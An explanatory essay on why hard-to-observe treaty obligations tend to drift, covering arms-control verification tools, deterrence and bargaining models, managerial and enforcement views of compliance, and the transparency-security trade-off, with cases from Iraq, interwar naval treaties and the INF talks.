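# Verifiability of treaty obligations: why promises that are hard to observe drift, and what this means for agreements on AI

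## What is a verifiable obligation, and what counts as drift?

A treaty is a written agreement by which states bind themselves under international law. It usually contains many obligations, each a specific promise to do or not do something. No world police force enforces these promises, so the parties have to check, alone or through an organisation they set up together, whether the others are keeping them. An obligation is verifiable to the extent that the parties can tell whether it is being kept. The practice of checking, and most of its vocabulary, comes from arms control, which limits nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional weapons. Agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same problem, except that the parties have to check chips and software instead of missiles.

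Some promises are far easier to check than others. Suppose State A signs a treaty with its rival, State B, and promises to shut a named reactor at a site both sides know by 1 January, and to do no design work on nuclear weapons. A running reactor gives off heat, needs fuel and cannot move. Design work needs trained people, computers and an office, and the same people could be doing lawful physics there. Both promises may be in the same article of the treaty, and State A may mean both, but State B has a good chance of catching a breach of the first and a poor chance of catching a breach of the second.

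### Monitoring, verification, compliance and implementation

Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution*, an essay on how international organisations judge arms control cases, defines monitoring as gathering data relevant to an obligation, and verification as the judgement, made at the political level, of whether a party is complying. Popular usage treats the two as the same thing, and so do some specialists. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre, defines verification as the whole process of gathering information, analysing it and reaching a judgement. Ifft's narrower definition is worth keeping because the two activities fail in different ways. Monitoring fails if, for example, clouds hide a reactor when the satellite passes. Verification can fail even when the pictures are excellent,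 because somebody still has to decide what they mean.

Who judges compliance varies by treaty. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that in the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, each party analyses the data and decides for itself. The data may remain ambiguous after careful work, or the treaty text may not settle which activities it forbids, so the assessment is nearly always a matter of judgement and sometimes a political one. According to Ifft, inspectors under these treaties may record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". Treaties with many members usually leave the collective verdict to a governing body of member states.

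Compliance, which verification tries to establish, means that State A is in fact abiding by its obligation, whether or not anyone else knows it. Implementation means the steps State A takes to put the obligation into effect, such as an order to the reactor's operator or a law that makes weapons design a crime. State A can implement an obligation without complying with it, for example by passing the law but letting a secret laboratory carry on. It can also comply without implementing anything. If it has never employed a weapons designer, it keeps its promise not to design weapons without taking any steps, and its compliance is little evidence of what the treaty achieved.

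### The tools

National technical means are the satellites, aircraft, seismic stations and other sensors that State B runs without State A's cooperation. UNIDIR and VERTIC say that the term is also a euphemism for everything a state's intelligence services can collect, and that negotiators have tended to avoid defining it.

A declaration is State A's own account of what it has, where it is, and what condition it is in. State A provides a baseline at the start and updates it later. In a data exchange, both sides hand over the same type of information at the same time.

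In an on-site inspection, inspectors visit a facility under agreed rules. Most inspections are routine or come at short notice. Challenge inspections, which are rare, follow a suspected violation.

Continuous sensors monitor a facility between inspections. *Verification and implementation*, a teaching unit on arms control, describes cameras that can send a constant feed. Tamper-proof seals show whether anyone has opened a door or moved a container since the last visit.

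Insiders are engineers, officials or defectors who tell a foreign government, an international body or a journalist what they have seen. Their reports can reveal plans that leave no physical trace, but no treaty can schedule them. Relying on insiders may also conflict with treaty law. Treaties that expressly permit national technical means allow them only "in accordance with international law", a phrase that UNIDIR and VERTIC read as intended to rule out espionage.

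None of these is a "golden key", as Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) put it in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*. In the systems they describe, the parties regularly exchange data and check selected parts of it by other means. This works well for the reactor. State A declares the shutdown date, a satellite with a heat sensor confirms that the building has gone cold, an inspector seals the fuel store, and a camera watches the seal. Almost none of these steps works for the design work. Satellite images show only an office roof, the inspectors do not know which office to visit, and there is no obvious place to put a camera, so State B has to hope that an insider comes forward.

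### Correctness and completeness

State A's declaration can be incorrect, because something in it is false, or incomplete, because it leaves something out. This distinction comes from nuclear safeguards, the system the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. In a report to its governing board, the IAEA (2013) said that its comprehensive safeguards agreements give it both the right and the obligation to verify the correctness and completeness of states' declarations.

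An inspector can test correctness by taking the list to the site and counting, but to test completeness the agency has to look for things that are on no list and could be anywhere in the country. In an article in its *Bulletin*, the IAEA conceded that it could not deal with the completeness problem effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state concerned. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that the two tasks can call for different approaches and different degrees of intrusion. The agency's most favourable conclusion is that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains that this conclusion rests on having found no indication to the contrary, and that it offers credible assurance because absolute assurance is impossible. Ifft attributes this to the impossibility of proving a negative, since the inspectors may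 have gone to the wrong site, come on the wrong day or interviewed the wrong people. He also warns that this principle, taken to extremes, would leave every compliance question open for ever.

The two invented promises show how much verification depends on wording. Because the treaty names the reactor, completeness is hardly an issue, and State B needs to know only whether one statement about one building is true. If State A had promised to shut all its reactors, State B would also have to worry about a reactor it had never heard of. Under the other promise, State A declares no design work, so State B has no listed items to check for correctness and must instead find out whether State A has left anything out.

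### Observability is a matter of degree

Observability is the likelihood that other parties will notice, in time, whether a state is meeting an obligation. It ranges from very low to very high but never reaches certainty. UNIDIR and VERTIC consider complete verifiability unachievable and unnecessary, and instead look for a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to act. Hunger (2016), who led a research group on biological arms control in Hamburg, similarly expects a working mechanism for the treaty that bans biological weapons to move the parties from little confidence towards more.

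Noticing a violation in time matters as much as noticing it at all. If *p* is the chance that a single look reveals a violation, *n* is the number of looks State B gets before the violation has achieved its purpose, and the looks are independent, then the chance of noticing in time is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. To use invented figures, ten satellite passes, each with an even chance of catching the reactor in operation, give a 99.9 per cent chance of noticing in time. Ten looks, each with a one per cent chance of coming across the design team, give a little under 10 per cent. The formula probably overstates the chance in the second case, because inspectors who missed a laboratory this year because they had no hint that it existed will miss it next year for the same reason.

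The IAEA plans its work around both a required probability of detection and a deadline for detection. The deadline depends on the material. The IAEA estimates that a state with its facilities ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, but would need one to three months if the plutonium were still inside used reactor fuel. Monthly inspections that are adequate for the used fuel would therefore come too late for the metal. Observability thus depends partly on breakout time, the time a violator needs to gain a meaningful advantage once it starts cheating.

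Observability is therefore a property of each obligation, not of the treaty as a whole. A treaty described as "verifiable" may contain some promises that are easy to observe and others that are hard to observe. Small changes in wording can make an obligation much easier or harder to observe. The 1996 treaty against nuclear test explosions bans the explosion, which can be detected because it shakes the ground, but, as Ifft points out, it does not ban preparations for one. Observability also depends on who is looking. A state with its own satellites and a large analytical staff may easily check an obligation that a small state can judge only through an international organisation. Some obligations are hard to verify even when the activity is fully visible, because the activity is dual-use, meaning that it has both permitted and prohibited uses. State B's inspectors could read the code written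 by State A's physicists and still disagree about whether it models a warhead.

### Three forms of drift

Drift is a growing gap between what a state promised and what it does, without open withdrawal from the agreement. One missed deadline is not yet drift. Ifft classifies late submissions, incomplete data, unpaid contributions and mistakes by commanders who misunderstood their orders as technical or unintentional violations. Many such lapses end with an apology and a corrected form.

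The mildest form of drift is late or partial implementation. State A may postpone closing the reactor from January to June, then to the following year, or it may stop the reactor but keep the fuel loaded and the staff on the payroll. It may not be acting in bad faith, since the ministry may lack money. The definition deliberately includes such cases because State B faces the same gap whatever its cause.

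In self-serving interpretation, State A reads the text as permitting what it wants to do. It says that "design work" means only drawings of a complete bomb, and that computer models of metal under explosive shock are ordinary materials science. According to Podvig and Woolf, Moscow once made this kind of argument, defending a radar built in a prohibited location partly by proposing a new definition of the country's "periphery". Such readings are hard to deal with because some are honest, and vague drafting makes both honest and dishonest ones more likely.

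The gravest form of drift is concealed violation, in which State A does what it knows the treaty forbids and hides it. The IAEA lists concealment methods that its inspectors must consider, including false records, tampering with cameras and seals, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing nuclear material from another facility for the duration of the inspection. Some violations are easier to hide than others. State A could hardly hide a running reactor for long and would have to resort to delay or argument, but it could hide design work by moving its designers to an institute with a harmless name.

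Open breach differs from drift in that the state does not hide what it is doing and no longer claims to comply, as when State A restarts the reactor in front of the cameras and says so. A concealed violation can be just as serious, and may well be what lawyers call a material breach, which violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A state that withdraws uses the exit the treaty provides, which ends its obligations. Podvig and Woolf describe withdrawal as the extreme step, open to parties who have failed to settle a dispute over compliance. Drift may lead to open breach or withdrawal, or continue for decades without leading to either.

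### The claim, and what would count against it

The claim is that when a state stands to gain from not complying, its conduct will drift further from an obligation the less likely other parties are to notice in time, and that this low likelihood is itself a cause of the drift. This is a tendency, so a single government that keeps or breaks its word does not settle the matter. The claim covers only states that stand to gain from not complying, because a state with nothing to gain from breaking a promise doesn't need to be watched to keep it.

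Several kinds of evidence would count against the claim that obligations drift because they are hard to observe. One is a hard-to-observe obligation that states kept for years despite real temptation to break it, as later shown by archives, defectors or inspectors with full access. Another is easily observed obligations that drifted just as far, which would suggest that being observed matters little unless it has consequences. The strongest evidence would come from a change over time within one agreement. If inspectors leave a country, or a new satellite goes up, and the state behaves as it did before, observability probably isn't what drives its conduct.

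It is also hard to show that promises drift because they are hard to observe. Podvig and Woolf note that some of the treaties between Washington and Moscow did little more than formalize the forces that the two sides would probably have chosen anyway. If states accept close checking mainly on promises that are easy to keep, those promises will have good records even if the checking has no effect.

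The historical record is also biased, because drift on an obligation that is hard to observe may never be discovered. The record therefore understates the contrast that the claim predicts between visible and invisible obligations. This helps the claim's defenders, perhaps too much, because they can respond to any example of apparent compliance by suggesting that the state cheated undetected. That suggestion should carry no weight without evidence of cheating.

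## Why are visible promises kept while invisible ones drift?

Deterrence is the simplest explanation. Suppose State A would gain 10 units of advantage from secret weapons design if State B never noticed, and would end up 40 units worse off than an honest state if State B caught it. If *p* is the chance that State B notices in time, cheating is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 10 − 50*p*, on average. This is positive only while *p* is below 0.2, so a government that cared about nothing else would cheat whenever the risk of detection was below 20 per cent.

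The reactor and the design work fall on opposite sides of that line. In the earlier example, ten satellite passes gave State B a 99.9 per cent chance of noticing the reactor. With the same stakes, State A would lose almost 40 units on average by restarting it. Ten searches for the design team gave State B a little under a 10 per cent chance of finding it, and at that risk State A would gain about 5 units on average from the design work. State B could search more often, but with a one per cent chance each time it would need 23 searches to reach 20 per cent. It could instead threaten a penalty of about 95 units rather than 40. However, whether State A is deterred depends on its own estimates of these figures, which may be too high or too low.

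### A deal without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, extend this reasoning to two rivals who bargain over the same dispute period after period. One of them may secretly invest in arms. The other can watch only by its own means, such as spies, intercepted communications and overhead imagery. Under a deal, the watching state offers better terms for as long as it sees no cheating. If it does see cheating, both sides go back to life without a deal, which may mean an arms race, sanctions or war. Their Proposition 2 gives the condition under which such a deal can hold:

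δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*)

Coe and Vaynman label the two states the other way around. Here, State A is still the state that has promised not to arm, and State B is the one watching it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor: what one unit of value in the next period is worth now | 0.99 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret effort leaves State A newly armed | 0.1, then 0.3 |
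| τ | Chance that State B detects an effort that has not yet succeeded | to be worked out |
| *S* | Surplus: what the two states together gain from having the deal | 20 |
| *k* | Cost to State A of one period of effort | 1 |
| *W* − *V* | Gain from arming: State A's position once newly armed (*W*) minus its position after the deal has collapsed (*V*) | 40 |

The right-hand side is State A's temptation to build new weapons. State A pays *k* whether or not the effort succeeds. With probability λ it succeeds, and State A gets *W* instead of *V*, discounted by δ because the gain comes in the next period. The left-hand side is what State A puts at risk. State B can reward compliance with at most *S*, because if it gave more, it would do better to let the deal end. State A loses that reward if the effort succeeds, since everyone then sees the new weapons, or if the effort fails and State B detects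 it. The total probability of losing the reward is λ + τ(1 − λ).

With λ at 0.1, the temptation is −1 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 40, or 2.96. The left-hand side is 19.8 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which matches the temptation once τ reaches about 0.055. With λ at 0.3, the temptation grows to 10.88 and τ has to reach about 0.36. State B therefore has to detect more than one in three failed attempts, up from about one in eighteen.

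Holding *S* at 20 is a simplification. When δ is 0.99, the total that the two states can divide over time is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 100, so the example assumes that going without a deal destroys a fifth of it. If the alternative to a deal is immediate conflict, that fraction need not change with λ. But State B may prefer to tolerate State A's arming, and Coe and Vaynman's online appendix shows that what State A can expect without a deal then depends on λ. *S* and *W* − *V* would change too, so the example is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

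Coe and Vaynman draw several conclusions from the condition. The more skilled a state is in nuclear technology, the more closely its rival must watch it, because a secret effort is more likely to succeed quickly. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less watching than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads change the balance of power far less when a hundred are allowed. Dual-use technology makes compliance harder to tell from cheating and so lowers τ. They expect warships to be easier to limit without inspectors than cyber weapons of similar effect, because warships are large and hard to mistake for civilian ships.

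If the condition fails and both governments know it, the model predicts that they sign no treaty, so there is no promise to drift. Promises drift when circumstances change after signing. Suppose State B's chance of detection is 0.1 when the two sides sign, above the 0.055 required. Ten years later State A's engineers are better and λ has risen to 0.3. The text is the same and State B watches as carefully as before, but State A now gains by cheating. A treaty with many obligations can also contain some that fail the condition from the start, which stay in place because the parties want the rest. State A could in principle raise a low τ by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argue that such offers are rare because of the transparency–security trade-off, the risk that inspectors will also see other military secrets.

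### Detection without a response

So far the calculation has assumed that a violator is punished once State B catches it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this assumption was the weak point of the whole debate. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He raised the issue more famously in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) re-examined in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé wrote that a state that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" will cheat even if inspectors are very likely to find out.

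His point adds one term to the first calculation. Let *r* be the chance that State B punishes a violation it has detected, and suppose that an unpunished violator keeps its gain of 10. Cheating is then worth 10 − 50*pr*, which is positive while *pr* is below 0.2. If State B responds only half the time, it needs a 40 per cent chance of detection to deter cheating. If it responds less than one time in five, even certain detection does not deter cheating.

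The kind of response also matters. Iklé distinguished measures that restore the military situation as it would have been without the treaty from measures that go further and punish the violator. If State B only restores the balance, State A gains 10 when its cheating goes undetected and loses nothing when it is caught, so it can expect to gain from cheating unless detection is certain. Iklé described the violator's attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punishment burdens the injured side, which must spend more on defence and accept a more dangerous competition. Iklé doubted that governments would often do this. People around the world soon forget a violation, and the injured government may not want to endanger its other policies over one it can no longer undo.

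Roberts, writing when Iraq and North Korea were the main worries, found few cases in which outsiders had restored compliance without a change of regime. In treaties with many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them, a further difficulty that Iklé barely considered. Middle Eastern parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's cheating, and East Asian parties showed little in Iraq's.

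Violations can also be hard to prove. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. According to Roberts, the administration's failure to prove this left many allies doubting American evidence in general. He adds that other governments may find it easier to argue about evidence than to act on it. Low observability therefore probably weakens deterrence in two ways. State B is less likely to notice that State A is designing weapons, and if it does notice, its evidence will be an informant's report or an intercepted call, which its allies can dispute and which it may not want to publish for fear of losing the source. Few people would dispute a photograph of steam rising from a reactor that should be cold. By the same reasoning, a promise that everyone can observe will also drift if the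 violator expects no response.

### Drift without a plan to cheat

Much drift probably begins less deliberately than deterrence theory assumes, since the theory treats State A as a single actor making one decision. Poor observability can contribute to this kind of drift too.

People shift their effort towards whatever is measured. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies employers who want several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Critics fear, for example, that teachers paid by their pupils' test scores will neglect curiosity and clear writing in favour of whatever the test covers. In the paper's model, a building contractor divides his time between care, which the homeowner cannot measure, and finishing on schedule, which she can. His fatigue depends only on his total hours, so he spends each hour on whatever pays best. If she offers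 a bonus only for punctuality, he spends no time on care. If a careless job is worthless to her, her best contract is a flat fee with no bonus, because the contractor will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and does not mind how she asks him to divide it.

State A's nuclear regulator could face the same choice. If foreign inspectors visit the reactor every month and nobody asks about the physics institutes, a director with too few staff will send them to the reactor. Strict verification of one obligation can therefore weaken compliance with the one next to it. A state that meant to cheat would also shift its effort away from the reactor, which it can't hide, to an office that it can. But strict verification has this effect only when the tasks compete for the same people or money. Holmström and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding the measured task gets stronger when work on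 it makes the other task easier. The records that State A keeps for inspectors, for example, might help it find scientists who are working on weapons without permission. Treaty partners also don't pay each other wages, so the analogy is little help in estimating the size of the effect. One of Holmström and Milgrom's remedies still applies, which is to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. State A could set up a separate office whose only duty is to watch the institutes.

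Vague terms leave room for self-serving readings, which last longer when outsiders cannot see the conduct they cover. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes how the Reagan administration tested parts of a space-based missile defence under a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union. Congress insisted on the traditional reading of the treaty, which prohibited tests of missile-defence "components". A special legal unit in the Defense Department checked each planned test against an intricate set of internal rules. It usually concluded that the device was not a component, often because of limits on its power that the testers knew about but outsiders could not necessarily observe. Chayes and Chayes think that the unit applied its rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and the United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests justified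 in the same way.

When the conduct is visible, the other party can object. In the 1970s the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos during construction work, although it had promised not to conceal such sites from Soviet satellites. The two sides settled the matter in SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which prohibited shelters that interfered with monitoring. But the other party may also see the conduct and let it pass. Some observers thought that American silence about earlier Soviet radars had encouraged Moscow to build one in a place that was harder to justify. State B could not object to State A's private definition of "design work", because it would never learn of it.

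Governments also hedge when they cannot see whether the other side is complying. Suppose, again with invented figures, that State A would lose 30 if it kept its promise while State B secretly broke the same one. State A could prevent the loss with a small secret programme costing 5, which would also break the promise. The programme is worthwhile if State A thinks the chance that State B is cheating is above one in six. Suppose its initial estimate is one in three. For the reactor type of obligation, ten looks that find nothing cut the estimate to about 0.05 per cent, so State A does not need the programme. Ten fruitless looks for a design team cut it only to about 31 per cent, so State A starts the programme. State B makes the same calculation about State A, so each correctly suspects the other, and both break a promise they would have preferred to keep.

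When a state has a reputation for concealment, complying may do little to convince others, as happened with Iraq. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them when sanctions ended. US intelligence nevertheless concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons. Analysts relied almost entirely on presumption, because a lack of direct evidence was what they expected from a country that had hidden so much before. A government that gets little credit for keeping an obligation others can't observe loses one of the main reasons for keeping it.

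Some agencies cannot do what their government has promised. Chayes and Chayes report that four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals, as the treaty required. The great majority of the others were developing countries, most of which lacked the expertise to collect the figures. By contrast, any state can refrain from exploding a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere. Rich countries also have gaps in capacity. Iraq bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany for its nuclear weapons programme, even though both countries had comparatively strong export controls.

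A government's obligation to control thousands of firms or laboratories is hard for both foreigners and the government itself to observe, for much the same reason. If State A cannot find the illegal exporters on its own territory, the obligation will drift even if State A wants to keep it, and State B will have trouble detecting the drift. Low observability and drift would then both result from the activity being dispersed, which complicates the claim that one causes the other. Better foreign monitoring would help only if it gave State A information it lacked or embarrassed it into hiring more inspectors.

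Finally, critics at home cannot campaign against a violation they don't know about. Dai, a political scientist who studies how treaty bodies obtain information about compliance, has also examined how domestic pressure can enforce treaties without formal penalties. Chayes and Chayes describe how the widely publicised decline of East African elephants in the 1980s led members of the treaty on endangered species to ban the ivory trade. Japan, a major buyer, had the legal right to opt out. It accepted the ban under foreign pressure, and the head of its Environment Agency argued for doing so to avoid isolation. An opposition politician in State A could campaign about a reactor that was still running after the deadline, but she is unlikely to hear about the design team, and telling her may be a crime. In a closed dictatorship, domestic pressure is weak for both obligations, so it cannot explain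 a difference between them there.

### Calculated cheating or muddle?

Scholars disagree about which of these causes matter most. On the enforcement view, states break promises when they benefit from doing so, so a demanding treaty needs good detection and credible penalties. Chayes and Chayes, who founded the rival managerial school, accept that deliberate violation happens but consider it infrequent. They argue that more often the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to comply, or the required change takes longer than the treaty allows. They would respond with procedures for settling disputes, financial and technical help, and openness about each party's conduct. A state that must repeatedly explain suspicious conduct eventually runs out of excuses and has to either comply or defy the rule openly, which even powerful states find uncomfortable.

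Their case starts from a general tendency to comply. Governments, they argue, save time by following an existing rule instead of repeatedly recalculating their interests. They rarely sign treaties that ignore those interests, and long negotiations may change what they take their interests to be. Officials also feel bound by law, and anyone who proposes an outright violation inside a ministry has a lot of persuading to do. None of these reasons depends on other countries being able to observe compliance, so on this view many unobserved promises should hold. The Pentagon's legal unit is a partial example. It restrained the tests even though Moscow could not check its work, but it also judged its own side's compliance by its own rules.

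Chayes and Chayes admit that statistics could prove neither this general tendency to comply nor the opposite assumption, that states keep their word only when it suits them. They adopt the first because they find it more useful for improving compliance. Their judgement that deliberate violation is infrequent is harder to accept for obligations that are difficult to observe, because successful secret violations are missing from the record. Eight years later, with more evidence available, including revelations about illicit Soviet work on biological weapons, Roberts concluded that some states sign arms control agreements intending to cheat. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied to the managerial school that good compliance often reflects undemanding promises. Dai notes that they also found that the expectation of punishment helped to sustain some agreements between Washington and Moscow that had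 no formal penalties.

If an obligation is hard to observe, the enforcement view predicts that states will drift from it wherever the temptation is strong, even when the wording is clear and they are able to comply. They would hide their violations, and would comply better if detection improved or penalties grew. The managerial view predicts drift mainly where the wording is loose or the administration is weak. Most of that drift would be unconcealed, and clearer rules, more time and outside help would reduce it. Under both views, openness should improve compliance, either because it raises the risk of punishment or because it makes conduct harder to excuse. Evidence that compliance rises when inspectors arrive therefore cannot show which view is right.

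A better test is an obligation that is clear, easy to keep, tempting to break and hard to observe. The promise not to design weapons comes close if the treaty defines weapons design well, since State A needs no money or expertise to refrain. On the managerial view, State A has little excuse for breaking such a promise, and most states can be expected to keep it. On the enforcement view, this is the promise states are most likely to break in secret.

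Chayes and Chayes describe one of the clearest cases outside arms control. From 1954, governments tried to reduce oil pollution at sea by limiting how much oil a tanker could discharge with its ballast water on each voyage. They tightened the limits repeatedly, with only modest results, because it was so hard to monitor what captains did on the open ocean. In 1978 they instead required every new tanker to have separate ballast tanks, which keep the oil and water apart. The tanks were expensive for shipowners but easy for shipping authorities to check, and compliance came close to 100 per cent.

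The old limits were numerical, so vague wording probably doesn't explain why they failed. The new rule succeeded even though it cost money. Both facts suggest that observability was a cause. But the new tanks also prevented captains from mixing oil with ballast water even when nobody was watching. Environmental groups had also gained influence, and the big oil companies had stopped siding with the shipowners.

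## Why do states not simply agree to more inspection?

The transparency–security trade-off can be severe when a state admits inspectors to a missile factory. Besides checking compliance, they may learn where the state keeps its other weapons, how well they work and how to destroy them. The trade-off is mild when a port official checks whether a tanker has separate ballast tanks, because the check reveals little that the shipowner wants to hide.

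### A minimum and a maximum

Coe and Vaynman extend their model of a deal without inspectors by letting State A open itself to monitoring. Openness raises τ, State B's chance of detection, but it may also raise what State B could get out of a war or an arms race, because State B now knows its rival better. Their Proposition 3 therefore sets two conditions for a deal. The first is the condition from the earlier model, with the higher τ, and with the surplus and the temptation recalculated for a State A that is now easier to attack. It fixes a minimum level of openness, below which State A would cheat. The second fixes a maximum:

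1 + δ*C* − *k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

*C* is what State B can expect from a conflict with a State A that has let inspectors in, and it rises as State A becomes more open. *V* is what State A can expect if the deal collapses after it has expelled the inspectors. The left-hand side adds up what the two governments could get by walking away. State B could wait one period and then use what the inspectors had found, and State A could expel the inspectors and arm openly. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two sides divide before either acts. The right-hand side is the total value to be divided. If the left-hand side is larger, no division of the benefits keeps both governments in the deal.

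The invented figures from the earlier example show how the two limits can cross. With δ at 0.99, the total is 100. Suppose that without a deal the two sides go straight into conflict, which leaves State B with 50 and State A with 30. Suppose also that a newly armed State A would have 70. With λ at 0.3 and *k* at 1, the second condition holds only while *C* is below about 59, so inspections can improve State B's prospects by at most about 9 units.

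Without inspectors, the level of detection, τ, is 0.1, which is too low for a deal. Suppose every extra 0.1 of detection shifts 1.5 units of military advantage from State A to State B. State A would then cheat unless τ reached about 0.48, and would accept a τ of up to about 0.70, so any level in between supports a deal. If every extra 0.1 shifts 3 units instead, the minimum rises to about 0.82, because inspections leave State A weaker and so make new weapons more valuable to it. The maximum falls to about 0.40, so no level of inspection satisfies both governments, even though both would gain from a deal that each could trust the other to keep. The deal fails because State B can't credibly promise not to exploit what it would see if it watched closely enough to keep State A from arming.

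Coe and Vaynman also prove that without the trade-off a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. This holds even for a state that looks too dangerous to deal with because it could arm quickly and decisively. Suppose that monitoring is perfect and reveals only whether a state is complying. If State A cheats, State B knows at once and responds as fast as it would have without a deal. The deal has not weakened State B militarily, and both sides have saved the expense of arming for as long as it lasted. Monitoring does not even need to be perfect, because State A is better off under the deal and could lose that benefit by cheating.

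The proof assumes that enough access makes detection certain, and that inspectors cost little compared with weapons. Both assumptions are reasonable for State A's reactor but harder to defend for its design work. To be nearly certain of finding the designers, State B would have to watch much of State A's scientific workforce, and it would almost certainly learn other things in the process. Inspecting activities that are hard to observe will therefore often involve a severe trade-off as well.

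Coe and Vaynman similarly compare producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb, with turning it into a weapon. Production is slow and needs a few large plants, while the weapons work is quick and small. A state could do that work at any of many military bases and pass it off as testing conventional explosives, so inspectors would need access to every base. An inspector would also come across fewer secrets in a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant plants, than in one where the army runs them.

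### Iraq, battleships and missiles

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but its intelligence agencies could not provide it. Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Intrusive inspections might have settled the matter, but they also threatened Saddam's life. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, point out that Washington was also helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA penetrated the United Nations inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to Saddam's palaces or to sites of the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them, and the Office was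 responsible both for concealing the weapons programmes and for guarding him.

That pattern proves less than it seems to, because an office with both duties would have turned inspectors away for either reason. Better evidence comes from captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq also kept resisting after it had suspended the programmes and had much less to hide. American officials took the resistance as a sign of guilt. The case suggests that refusing to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating when a state has other secrets at the same sites.

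Neutral inspectors could report on compliance and keep everything else they learn to themselves. Coe and Vaynman accept that this could work in principle, but the inspected state must believe that its enemy has not infiltrated the inspectors. In Iraq, the enemy reportedly had infiltrated them.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships in treaties signed at Washington and London, but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. The naval treaties had no inspections because nobody thought they needed any. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty judged in 1932 that spies might miss a small excess in tonnage but would soon hear of a large one. Soldiers and aircraft were harder to count usefully, because conscription gave a country millions of trained civilians and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers.

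Inspection could have helped, and British and French officials thought it had worked in Germany, where the victors had imposed it after 1918. But Britain would not accept inspection at home, because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty feared exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers were worried partly about what France would learn. Britain had guaranteed France against German attack under the 1925 Treaty of Locarno, and inspectors would have shown the French how little Britain could do to honour that guarantee. The evidence for these motives is fairly good because it comes from internal papers, whereas in public a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always cite security.

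The third case covers two rounds of talks between Washington and Moscow on banning intermediate-range missiles, which were moved by truck and could escape satellites. In the first round, in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of missile-related sites at any time and place. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth and radar technology. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for access to only one missile factory, where a sensor at the gate would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. This was a form of managed access, which is inspection under rules that shield information irrelevant to compliance, and it helped make possible the 1987 treaty that eliminated the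 missiles.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet leadership had meanwhile changed its mind about the danger of inspections, concluding that the generals who opposed them were mainly trying to avoid embarrassment over waste and incompetence. How severe the trade-off was therefore depended partly on whom the leaders believed, as well as on what inspectors could see.

### Technologies that resist inspection

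Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why the trade-off is worse for some weapons than for others. Almost every military technology is dual-use to some degree, so that label alone explains little, and they use two properties instead. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use from physical features, production methods, deployment patterns and the time needed to convert one into the other. The other side has to monitor more closely when distinguishability is low. The second is integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If a technology is highly integrated, inspectors who come to check one thing can learn about many others.

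They tested the resulting predictions on 24 technologies. Because some of these changed character over time, this gave 29 cases.

| Type of technology | Predicted prospects for agreement | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Best | 2 | Agreements on long-range missiles from the 1970s and on weapons in orbit in 1967 |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Modest, with intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, but none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
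| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Modest, with national intelligence or restricted inspection | 16 | Limits on many conventional weapons, eight of them without cooperative monitoring |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | Worst: a "dead zone" | 5 | No limits on cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles or space technology since 1970, but a treaty banning biological weapons |

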